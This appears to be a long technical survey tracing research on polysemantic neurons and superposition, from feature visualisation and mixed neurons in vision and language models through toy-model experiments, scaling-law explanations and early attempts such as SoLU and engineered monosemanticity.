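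Unlike dataset examples, which show only what accompanies a neuron's firing, a visualisation shows what causes it. But each run normally produces one extreme image, which may omit a second, unrelated trigger. Visualisations can also be misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a "fooling circuit" that someone can embed in a network to make its visualisations show almost anything, without changing its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This takes deliberate tampering, so it doesn't discredit ordinary visualisations, but it is a reason to check them against real images.

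### Are single neurons special?

Szegedy and colleagues questioned the focus on single neurons. They collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random directions, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an image classifier. For both neurons and random directions, the images in each set resembled one another. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

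Szegedy and colleagues judged rows of images by eye and did not count how often each kind of direction made sense. Looking only at the top images may also make a random direction seem more coherent than it is. A random direction is a weighted mixture of all the neurons, so an image can reach the top because one heavily weighted neuron fires very hard. The top ten images would then look coherent even if those in the rest of the direction's range were a jumble. One neuron in the digit network is captioned "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". In hindsight this might be a neuron with two meanings, but Szegedy and colleagues did not remark on it.

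*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the claim quantitatively by randomly rotating AlexNet's activation space. If any direction is as good as any other, the rotated axes should be as interpretable as the originals, but if training tends to align concepts with neurons, they should be less interpretable. The test compared where each axis fired with the image regions that people had labelled with a concept. Interpretability fell significantly after rotation. In the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than neurons did, which fits both results.

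Mixed neurons would not have surprised the connectionists of the 1980s, who expected a single unit to mean nothing by itself. Mixed neurons became an anomaly once there was evidence that training tends to give individual neurons a single meaning.

### From facets to mixtures

Nguyen and colleagues began with a milder problem. A classifier's output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront, and earlier visualisations mixed the two in one picture. To separate them, they represented each image in the class by its activation vector in a late layer and sorted the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. This gave separate pictures of the produce, the cashier and the shopfront.

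Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that excited each hidden neuron most. Some neurons in the late layers looked like "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts" rather than facets of one concept, which they believed nobody had reported before. One neuron seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so perhaps it detected "something underwater". They thought that their clusters might have been impure, or that the neuron might really be a mixture because the network uses it to recognise many classes. Two other methods, which trace a neuron's response back to the pixels, did not settle which explanation was right.

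*Feature Visualization* made the ambiguity harder to explain away. It optimised several images at once, penalising similarity between them. For most of the neurons shown, the images were variations on a theme, such as different kinds of ball. For unit 4e:55, which *Zoom In* would later use as its example, they were cats, foxes and cars. No single description like "something underwater" covers all three. The article concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units", and admitted to having almost no clue how to choose better directions, or whether better ones exist. The description in *Zoom In* omits foxes, so the list of meanings is partly an interpretation.

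*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) contains an early use, possibly the first, of the word "polysemantic" for such neurons. It mentions "'poly-semantic' neurons that respond to a mixture of salient ideas", and the hyphen and inner quotation marks suggest that the word was new. Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

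As a remedy, they suggested rotating the axes until the components separated. But a rotation produces exactly as many axes as there are neurons, so it can separate all the features only if there are no more features than neurons. They also used matrix factorisation, a relative of dictionary learning, to write the activations for one image as a sum of a few groups of neurons. They wanted fewer groups than neurons, so that a person would have less to read, and each new image needed its own groups. The tools were close to those of 2023, but they did not assume in this work that a layer holds more features than it has neurons.

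The following year, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which Olah co-wrote, moved from neurons to whole activation vectors. It took one vector from each of a million images, arranged them on a map by similarity, averaged the vectors in each cell of a grid and visualised the averages. It argued that a network rarely uses neurons in isolation, and compared studying them singly to trying to understand English from its 26 letters instead of its words. The atlas avoids the problem of mixed neurons without explaining it. An averaged vector still contains every feature that its images have in common, and the map doesn't separate those features.

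### The car detector and the word "superposition"

*Zoom In* based its explanation on the weights between neurons whose meanings were already fairly clear. In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, the car detector's incoming weights make it fire when windows appear at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Its outgoing weights spread the car feature over the next layer's dog detectors.

The network had already isolated cars before it mixed them with dogs, so Olah and colleagues inferred that the mixing was not just a by-product of difficulty telling the two apart. They called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate" and suggested that the network does this "presumably to pack more features" into a fixed supply of neurons. They named this superposition, and noted that it could work because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of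 dimensions.

Olah and colleagues observed that a feature was spread over neurons with other jobs. They guessed that the purpose was to make room for extra features, as the word "presumably" indicates. Later work defines superposition by those extra features, which nobody had observed.

Arora and Goh both used "superposition" in 2016 for vectors that are sums of meaningful parts. *Zoom In* seems to be the earliest publication to use it to explain polysemantic neurons, although Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 keynote. Goh links the two lines of work, since he argued in 2016 that a vector can store far more atoms than it has entries and later co-wrote *Zoom In*. The essay's contribution notes credit him with other findings and give no source for the idea of superposition.

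Goh had also already combined the concept of superposition with dictionary learning, using the method on a network's hidden layers. Yet the essay, which includes the concept, proposes two other remedies: "unfolding" a network so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features, or training networks that have no such neurons. It does not recommend dictionary learning, although its acknowledgements thank Bruno Olshausen, an inventor of sparse coding, for comments and support.

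### How common are mixed neurons?

Most early reports show chosen examples, which are weak evidence of how common mixed neurons are. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. Michael Petrov and Goh found the best-known neuron while looking through dataset examples. According to OpenAI, it responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

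These triggers have almost nothing visual in common, but most people would say they belong to one idea. A neuron is polysemantic only if its triggers are unrelated, and a person has to judge whether they are. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would probably classify this neuron differently.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side, of which 76 per cent were interpretable, 18 per cent were polysemantic and 6 per cent did not yet make sense. The 18 per cent is nine neurons, so the true share in that layer could be anywhere from about 10 to 31 per cent. Even so, polysemantic neurons were a substantial minority in a layer where most neurons were interpretable. The proportions seem to be reversed in large language models, where Elhage and colleagues say clean neurons are rare.

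CLIP also had features without a dedicated neuron. The OpenAI team noticed that it could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. The concept did not split neatly into "California" and "city" either. They suspected that CLIP stores it as a direction or in some more complicated form. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own. The neuron for Donald Trump, for example, fires weakly for Mike Pence and helps represent him. Because the neurons involved are related to the person, this looks more like building a concept out of meaningful parts than like packing unrelated features together.

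### Compound words in language models

The most systematic search for superposition among neurons came after the theory. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which detect a feature from at most k neurons, and varied k from 256 down to 1 to see how few neurons were enough.

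Their evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The models read these as two tokens, so some early layer has to recognise the combination. For each compound, the team looked for neurons that fire on the pair but not on either word without the other. They found many that seemed nearly perfect, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

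Three neurons in one layer show how the model could still recognise "social security". Each fires on the phrase and mostly not on pairs that contain only one of the two words. Each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations is higher for "social security" than for almost every other combination in the text. Word pairs are ideal for this scheme because only one pair can end at any given token, so two of these features are never active together.

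The team also checked the weights against their idealised calculation, which predicts that neurons in superposition have large input weights and large negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one acts as a threshold that stops weak interference from making the neuron fire. In all seven models the predicted pattern was strongest in the early layers, and the team concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

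Other neurons, mostly in the middle layers, looked monosemantic. One fires on French text. Setting its activation to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French by 8 per cent and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, doing the same to a comparable neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a neuron has only one meaning, since a random sample of text can easily miss a rare second trigger.

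The study also revealed a flaw in the older method of reading only a neuron's top examples, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. In the smallest model, one neuron responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but on ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those would have called it a German neuron. The early surveys that relied on top examples may therefore have undercounted polysemantic neurons.

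Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They credited Arora's group with first observing superposition, which is fair if the word means that a vector is a sum of features, but less so if it means a shortage of dimensions, because Arora's explanation did not involve a shortage.

### What looking at neurons could not settle

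In this line of work, an instrument clearly came before the concept. The instrument was feature visualisation, which dates from 2009. The first reports of mixed neurons followed in 2016 and 2017, and the explanation by superposition in 2020. Dictionary learning played no part in finding the anomaly. In a Google blog post about the 2018 article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace their findings about neurons back to DeepDream, a 2015 program whose psychedelic pictures started a small art movement. Nobody made those pictures to test a theory of how networks store features. By 2023 the order had changed, and Gurnee and colleagues were checking weights for a pattern that theory predicted.

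Observation was much weaker at explaining the anomaly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from spreading features over several neurons, which also gives neurons several meanings. Researchers have since found in small models that training can produce such neurons for other reasons too. Probe results are similarly ambiguous. If detecting living female footballers takes three neurons, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may simply have one dedicated neuron each for "living", "female" and "footballer". This objection doesn't apply to the compound words, because the team saw the individual neurons firing on unrelated phrases.

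Researchers can act on the anomaly without deciding what causes it. *PURE* (2024) takes a vision neuron that responds to both mazes and hairy dogs and splits it into two "virtual" neurons, according to which circuit activates it.

Superposition differs from simple spreading in the number of features, which can't be determined by counting the meanings of each neuron. If the car feature spreads over five dog neurons, for example, counting gives five mixed neurons, but there is only one extra feature. The 21 compound words don't settle the number either, because even the smallest Pythia model has roughly 12,000 neurons. The argument that there are more features than neurons relies on how many word pairs the language contains, and nobody had a complete list of the pairs the model represents.

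## Toy-model experiments: what was shown about superposition in 2022 and since

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues worked around the lack of a complete list of features by generating artificial data from features they had invented. They trained very small networks to compress and restore the data, then read from the weights which features each network had kept.

### The model and its control

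Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error in it counts. This setup builds in the assumptions that features are sparse, that they outnumber the network's dimensions, and that some matter more than others.

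The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back, so there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The offsets b have two uses. A positive offset lets the network guess the average value of a feature it doesn't store, and a negative one cancels weak interference. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

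L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The control is the same network without the ReLU, so any difference between what the two networks store must come from the ReLU. The control's best solution is known to keep the m most important directions in the data and discard the rest.

The length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared projections of all the other columns onto the direction of Wᵢ measures how much feature i overlaps with other features. This sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, other features can together activate the readout as strongly as feature i does.

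### Twenty features in five dimensions

The first experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 70 per cent as important as the one before. The linear control kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important, while the most important kept their own dimensions. The extra features first appeared in antipodal pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity all the features were in superposition. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions produced much the same result.

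When the network had two dimensions for five features, it stored more of them as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it stored two at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The loss function explains why the ReLU matters so much. For the linear network, the loss behaves like

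Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second, which is interference, rises as they overlap. In a linear network, the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. For the ReLU network, Elhage and colleagues sorted the inputs by how many features are active. If features are very sparse, nearly every input has none or one. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, the interference is

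Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cause no error, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive ones. The main remaining error comes from inputs with two or more active features.

### Two features in one dimension, by hand

In the smallest case, two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, share one dimension. Each is active with probability p and, when active, is uniform between 0 and 1. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads back ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

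If only one feature is active, it comes back exactly. If both are active, the larger comes back reduced by the size of the smaller, and the smaller comes back as zero. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 come back as 0.5 and 0, so both errors are 0.3. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², which gives

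loss from sharing = p²/3

The alternative is to store x₁ perfectly and always guess the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of x₂:

loss from dropping one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss from sharing | Loss from dropping one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
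| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Without the ReLU, the same scheme would have twice the loss of dropping a feature, for any p and even with the best possible offsets.

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16. For the on-or-off features of Shi and colleagues, the threshold is 1/2 if the baseline guesses zero for the missing feature and 1/3 if it guesses the mean.

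Elhage and colleagues mapped this two-feature case by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The map has three regions, in which the network represents only the first feature, both features in the same dimension, or only the second feature. They describe the boundaries between these regions as phase changes. In the example above, the two loss curves cross at p = 4/7 with different slopes, so the better solution switches abruptly.

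Considering all possible weights makes the results more complicated. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without offsets and found that some of the transitions are smooth. He also found another solution, for dense features that are both important, in which the two directions are nearly the same and have a length of about 0.71. The network then stores a multiple of the features' sum and returns their average for both. In the example above, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and outputting its mean. A network without offsets can't output a mean for a dropped feature, which may be why this solution appeared in McGrath's analysis and not in the original one.

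### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study the arrangement of the features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They expected the number of dimensions per stored feature to fall smoothly as sparsity increased, but it stayed at one half over a wide range, because the features had formed antipodal pairs. To look at single features, they defined the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

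Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. The fractions clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. A larger network combines many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only with others in the same shape.

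In further runs, correlations between features changed their arrangement. The network gave perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together, if it had enough dimensions, and opposite directions to features that never did. When it had too few dimensions, it collapsed a correlated pair into a single direction that stored their sum. This matters for recovering the features later, because the network no longer represents the two separately.

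To Elhage and colleagues, the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably in part a quirk of their model. Later work supports this caution. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues found in 2026 that toy models trained on correlated data can instead form clusters and rings, in which overlapping features help reconstruct one another.

The number of features that can fit also has an upper limit, which Elhage and colleagues took from compressed sensing. If each feature is active with probability p and the network recovers its inputs accurately, the number of features per dimension grows at most in proportion to 1/(p log(1/p)). This limit is about seven times higher for features that occur once in a thousand inputs than for features that occur once in a hundred.

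### A network that computes with shared neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments, like a word embedding, has no neurons in the strict sense, so the experiments don't explain polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer to give it neurons. But a network that only has to reproduce its input doesn't need a hidden ReLU, and training produced solutions that avoided its effect, such as shifting every neuron into the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

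The network was therefore trained to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the ReLU, with inputs now between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature. With 40 neurons, this solution would cover only 20 of the 100 features.

When each feature was active on 30 per cent of inputs or more, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3 per cent, a small group of highly polysemantic neurons represented the less important features, while other neurons still represented one feature each. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic. One training process can therefore produce both single-feature and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, a mix researchers had already seen in vision models.

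Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Such a neuron appears to respond to a single feature on the inputs that activate it most, but its weaker activations come from several features. This matches what researchers saw in language models.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the shared neurons work. One neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but a false output of 4 for B. When B is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a false output of only ¼ for A. So nearly all the interference is from A to B. A second neuron suppresses the output for B whenever A would cause this error, and the final ReLU removes any negative remainder.

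This was evidence that a network can compute on features in superposition as well as store them. But the task is about as simple as a nonlinear task can be, because each output depends on a single input.

### Replications and a second toy model

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main plots with their own code, working from an early draft. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, later repeated the basic experiments and those with a ReLU on the hidden layer, and reported the same findings. These replications make a programming error very unlikely, but they don't show whether the model resembles a real network, because they all used the same model. The Redwood team noticed that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.

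A differently designed model is a better test of which results are general. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. They treated its dimensions as a budget, with feature i receiving a capacity of

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

This is Dᵢ written differently. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

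Each unit of capacity should go to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If each additional unit helps a feature less than the last, it makes sense to split dimensions between features. If each additional unit helps more than the last, it is best to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

In this model, the kurtosis of the features determines which case applies. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature whose mean is 0 and variance is 1, and it is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Sharing can be optimal only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. If a feature takes the values +a and −a with probability p/2 each and is otherwise zero, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing can be optimal only if p is below one third.

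At p = 1/20, features whose importance is above a cut-off each get a whole dimension. Features between roughly a tenth of the cut-off and the cut-off share dimensions, and features below that range get none. The cut-off depends on how many dimensions are available.

In both models, the network gives some features their own dimension, lets others share and ignores the rest, and greater sparsity leads to more sharing. But the feature directions in the Redwood model form one large, loosely structured block, while those in the other model form many small regular shapes, such as pentagons and tetrahedra. The three outcomes are therefore better supported than the regular shapes.

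### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Toy models also showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when every feature could have its own neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe how random initial weights can place two features closest to the same neuron, and how pressure towards sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep them there. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the mathematical analysis shows that some of these collisions will always produce polysemantic neurons, even when there are more neurons than features.

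Two features are likely to start at the same neuron even when neurons far outnumber features, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. If each of 100 features starts out nearest to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs on average will start at the same neuron, while at least 900 neurons will have no feature.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists another possible cause. Noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can favour spreading each feature over several neurons so that the feature isn't lost when one of them is switched off. Each of those neurons then ends up representing several features.

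Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemantic neurons contributes in a trained model. The causes need different remedies. A larger network might relieve a shortage of neurons, but it wouldn't reliably remove neurons that became polysemantic by accident.

### Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better, with loss falling as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed superposition as part of the reason. They took the 2022 toy model, gave its features different frequencies, and varied a training setting called weight decay to force either weak or strong superposition.

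Under weak superposition, the network stores the most common features without interference and leaves out the rest, so the loss is proportional to their total frequency. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two spread-out directions in m dimensions averages about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions but failed when a few features were far more common than the rest.

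They then tested the prediction on four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined each model's last matrix, which has one direction per token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for the part of the loss that width doesn't affect, they found that the rest fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

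The vocabulary supplies the complete list of features that studies of neurons lacked. It contains more than 50,000 tokens, while the space has a few thousand dimensions at most. Overlap is therefore unsurprising, because that many nonzero directions can't all be perpendicular. The exponent is more informative, but it has other possible explanations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, though mainly for a different regime. Models also get deeper as they get wider, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. As Shi and colleagues note, the analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers, which interpretability researchers most want to understand.

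Superposition may also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, presumably because an attacker can add up many small overlaps between features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which attacks stopped working once the layer was wide enough for features to have perpendicular directions, but they still consider it unresolved how much this mechanism matters in ordinary deep networks.

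### Limits on reading and computing

Storing a feature is useful only if later layers can read it. Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of k. The optimisation methods of compressed sensing need a width that grows roughly in proportion to k. The first limit is more relevant to networks because each layer begins by applying a linear map, although the ReLU that follows can do some of the decoding.

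Computing new features takes even more neurons. Shi and colleagues summarise a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute many logical ANDs, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both present. A detector for "social" followed by "security" is one example. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, as long as few are active at once. But a design that can be set up to compute any chosen list of ANDs can compute only about m²/log m of them if its depth and numerical precision are fixed. This is because specifying an ordered list of d ANDs takes about d log d bits, and the layers have only about m² weights in which to store them. The limit applies to general designs and doesn't rule out a smaller network for one particular list.

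The limit of about m²/log m is still far more than m, so in principle a network can compute many more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up, which mixed a little of the other features into each target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

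Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task with squared error, and the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among features, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. The 2022 absolute-value network shared its neurons under squared error, so the outcome depends on the combination of task, data and loss. The 2022 result is an example of computation in superposition, but there is no general rule yet for when training will produce it.

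### What carries over to real networks

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition and identify conditions that favour it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They trained their networks to reproduce a list of features they had chosen, using data they had made sparse, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token without being given a list of features.

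"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that its model is relevant to real networks mainly because it agrees with observations of real neurons. Clean and polysemantic neurons occur together in the same layer, and InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Neurons in the first layers of language models are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because those layers have to recognise many rare combinations of tokens. But all this was already known, and reproducing known facts is an easier test than predicting new ones. The study of compound words in the Pythia models a year later was a harder test, because it looked in real weights for a pattern that theory predicted.

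The toy model also assumes that features are directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, published two months later, accepted that superposition is real in toy models but expressed doubt that fixed directions could describe a network with many nonlinear steps.

A small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello soon provided a test of that assumption. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from its activations, but a linear one failed, which seemed to be evidence against linear features. Olah suggested that the model might represent a different set of features linearly. Neel Nanda confirmed this by showing that a linear probe worked if each square was described as "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white. Changing the activations along these directions also made the model predict moves that were legal on the altered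 board. This supports linear features in one small model, but doesn't show that the features outnumber the dimensions. It also shows that a feature can look nonlinear because the researcher has picked the wrong description of it.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because they wanted to list every feature in a model. With a complete list, researchers might be able to show that a model never engages in a certain kind of deception, or notice a dangerous feature nobody had thought to look for. They counted any method that produces such a list as a solution to superposition and proposed three approaches.

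The first approach that Elhage and colleagues proposed in "Toy Models of Superposition" was to build models without superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. They expected a large increase in loss for language models, which store information about many things that occur less than once in a million tokens. They suggested that the increase might be smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which have many neurons but run only some of them on each input. If so, these models should also have less superposition. Four years later, Shi and colleagues could find no direct test of this prediction.

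The second approach was to leave the model unchanged and look for an overcomplete set of directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". In the toy model the description is exact, because h is a weighted sum of the columns of W with mostly zero weights. For this trained network, that answered Goh's 2016 question of whether sparse coding was the true model of a network's activations or only an approximation.

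Finding the directions after training avoids any damage to the model's performance, but "Toy Models of Superposition" describes several difficulties. Nobody would know how many directions to look for. Training could no longer help reduce interference, since the superposition would already be there. The problem would also be dauntingly large for a large language model, perhaps involving a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

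The third approach combined the other two, by changing the model just enough to make the later search for directions easier.

In "Toy Models of Superposition", the concept of superposition thus led to sparse dictionary learning, but only as one of three options. The open question the paper treats as most important in practice is how to control whether superposition occurs, and the methods it lists are L1 penalties, adversarial training and different activation functions. The related work section in the original version discusses compressed sensing at length but has no passage on sparse coding. The later web version adds a passage that calls sparse coding "probably the most natural mathematical formulation" of the problem and mentions early success with a sparse autoencoder on toy data.

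## First attempts to act on the idea, 2022 to 2023: what was tried and why the sparse autoencoder won

Anthropic first tried to build networks without superposition, starting in June 2022, three months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. It gave up this approach and turned to decoding ordinary networks only after it had trained language models whose neurons fired one at a time and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Meanwhile, Conjecture showed on artificial data that a very simple sparse autoencoder could separate features that already overlapped.

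### An activation function that favours single neurons

The neurons of a transformer are in its MLP layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave these layers a new activation function:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share.

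| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving features their own neurons.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, let models of up to 50 billion parameters perform as well as ordinary ones within 5 per cent of their size.

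Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They read about 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35 to about 60 per cent. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The evaluators saw just 60 neurons from each model, so that 9-point rise could easily be due to chance.

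The LayerNorm that restored performance also allowed superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a feature spread across many neurons by dividing every entry by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels that division. The feature therefore regains its size unless a strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time. In an informal, unblinded check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the evaluators' test as well, because a neuron can seem to respond to only one thing when it fires strongly and still respond to others when it fires weakly.

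SoLU was only a partial success as a tool, but it provided some of the first evidence for the concept. Until then, researchers had favoured superposition mainly because it seemed more plausible than other explanations of polysemantic neurons. SoLU discouraged these neurons, and the models performed worse until an added LayerNorm let them overlap features again. If polysemantic neurons were merely an accident of training, discouraging them should have done little harm. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial. They had originally added the LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training could account for part of the recovery.

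### Steering training towards cleaner neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, looked for a way to make neurons respond to single features without worsening the network's performance. They generated 512 features, each active on one input in 64, and used a fixed random matrix to compress them into 64 numbers. Next, they trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They divided each neuron's largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all 512, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

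Jermyn and colleagues found that networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which block weak interference, so the researchers started every bias near −1. No neurons fired at that value and the network could not learn, so they let the biases drift back towards zero until neurons began to fire, then removed the drift for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, apart from a group of about 64 neurons that responded to a large share of the features.

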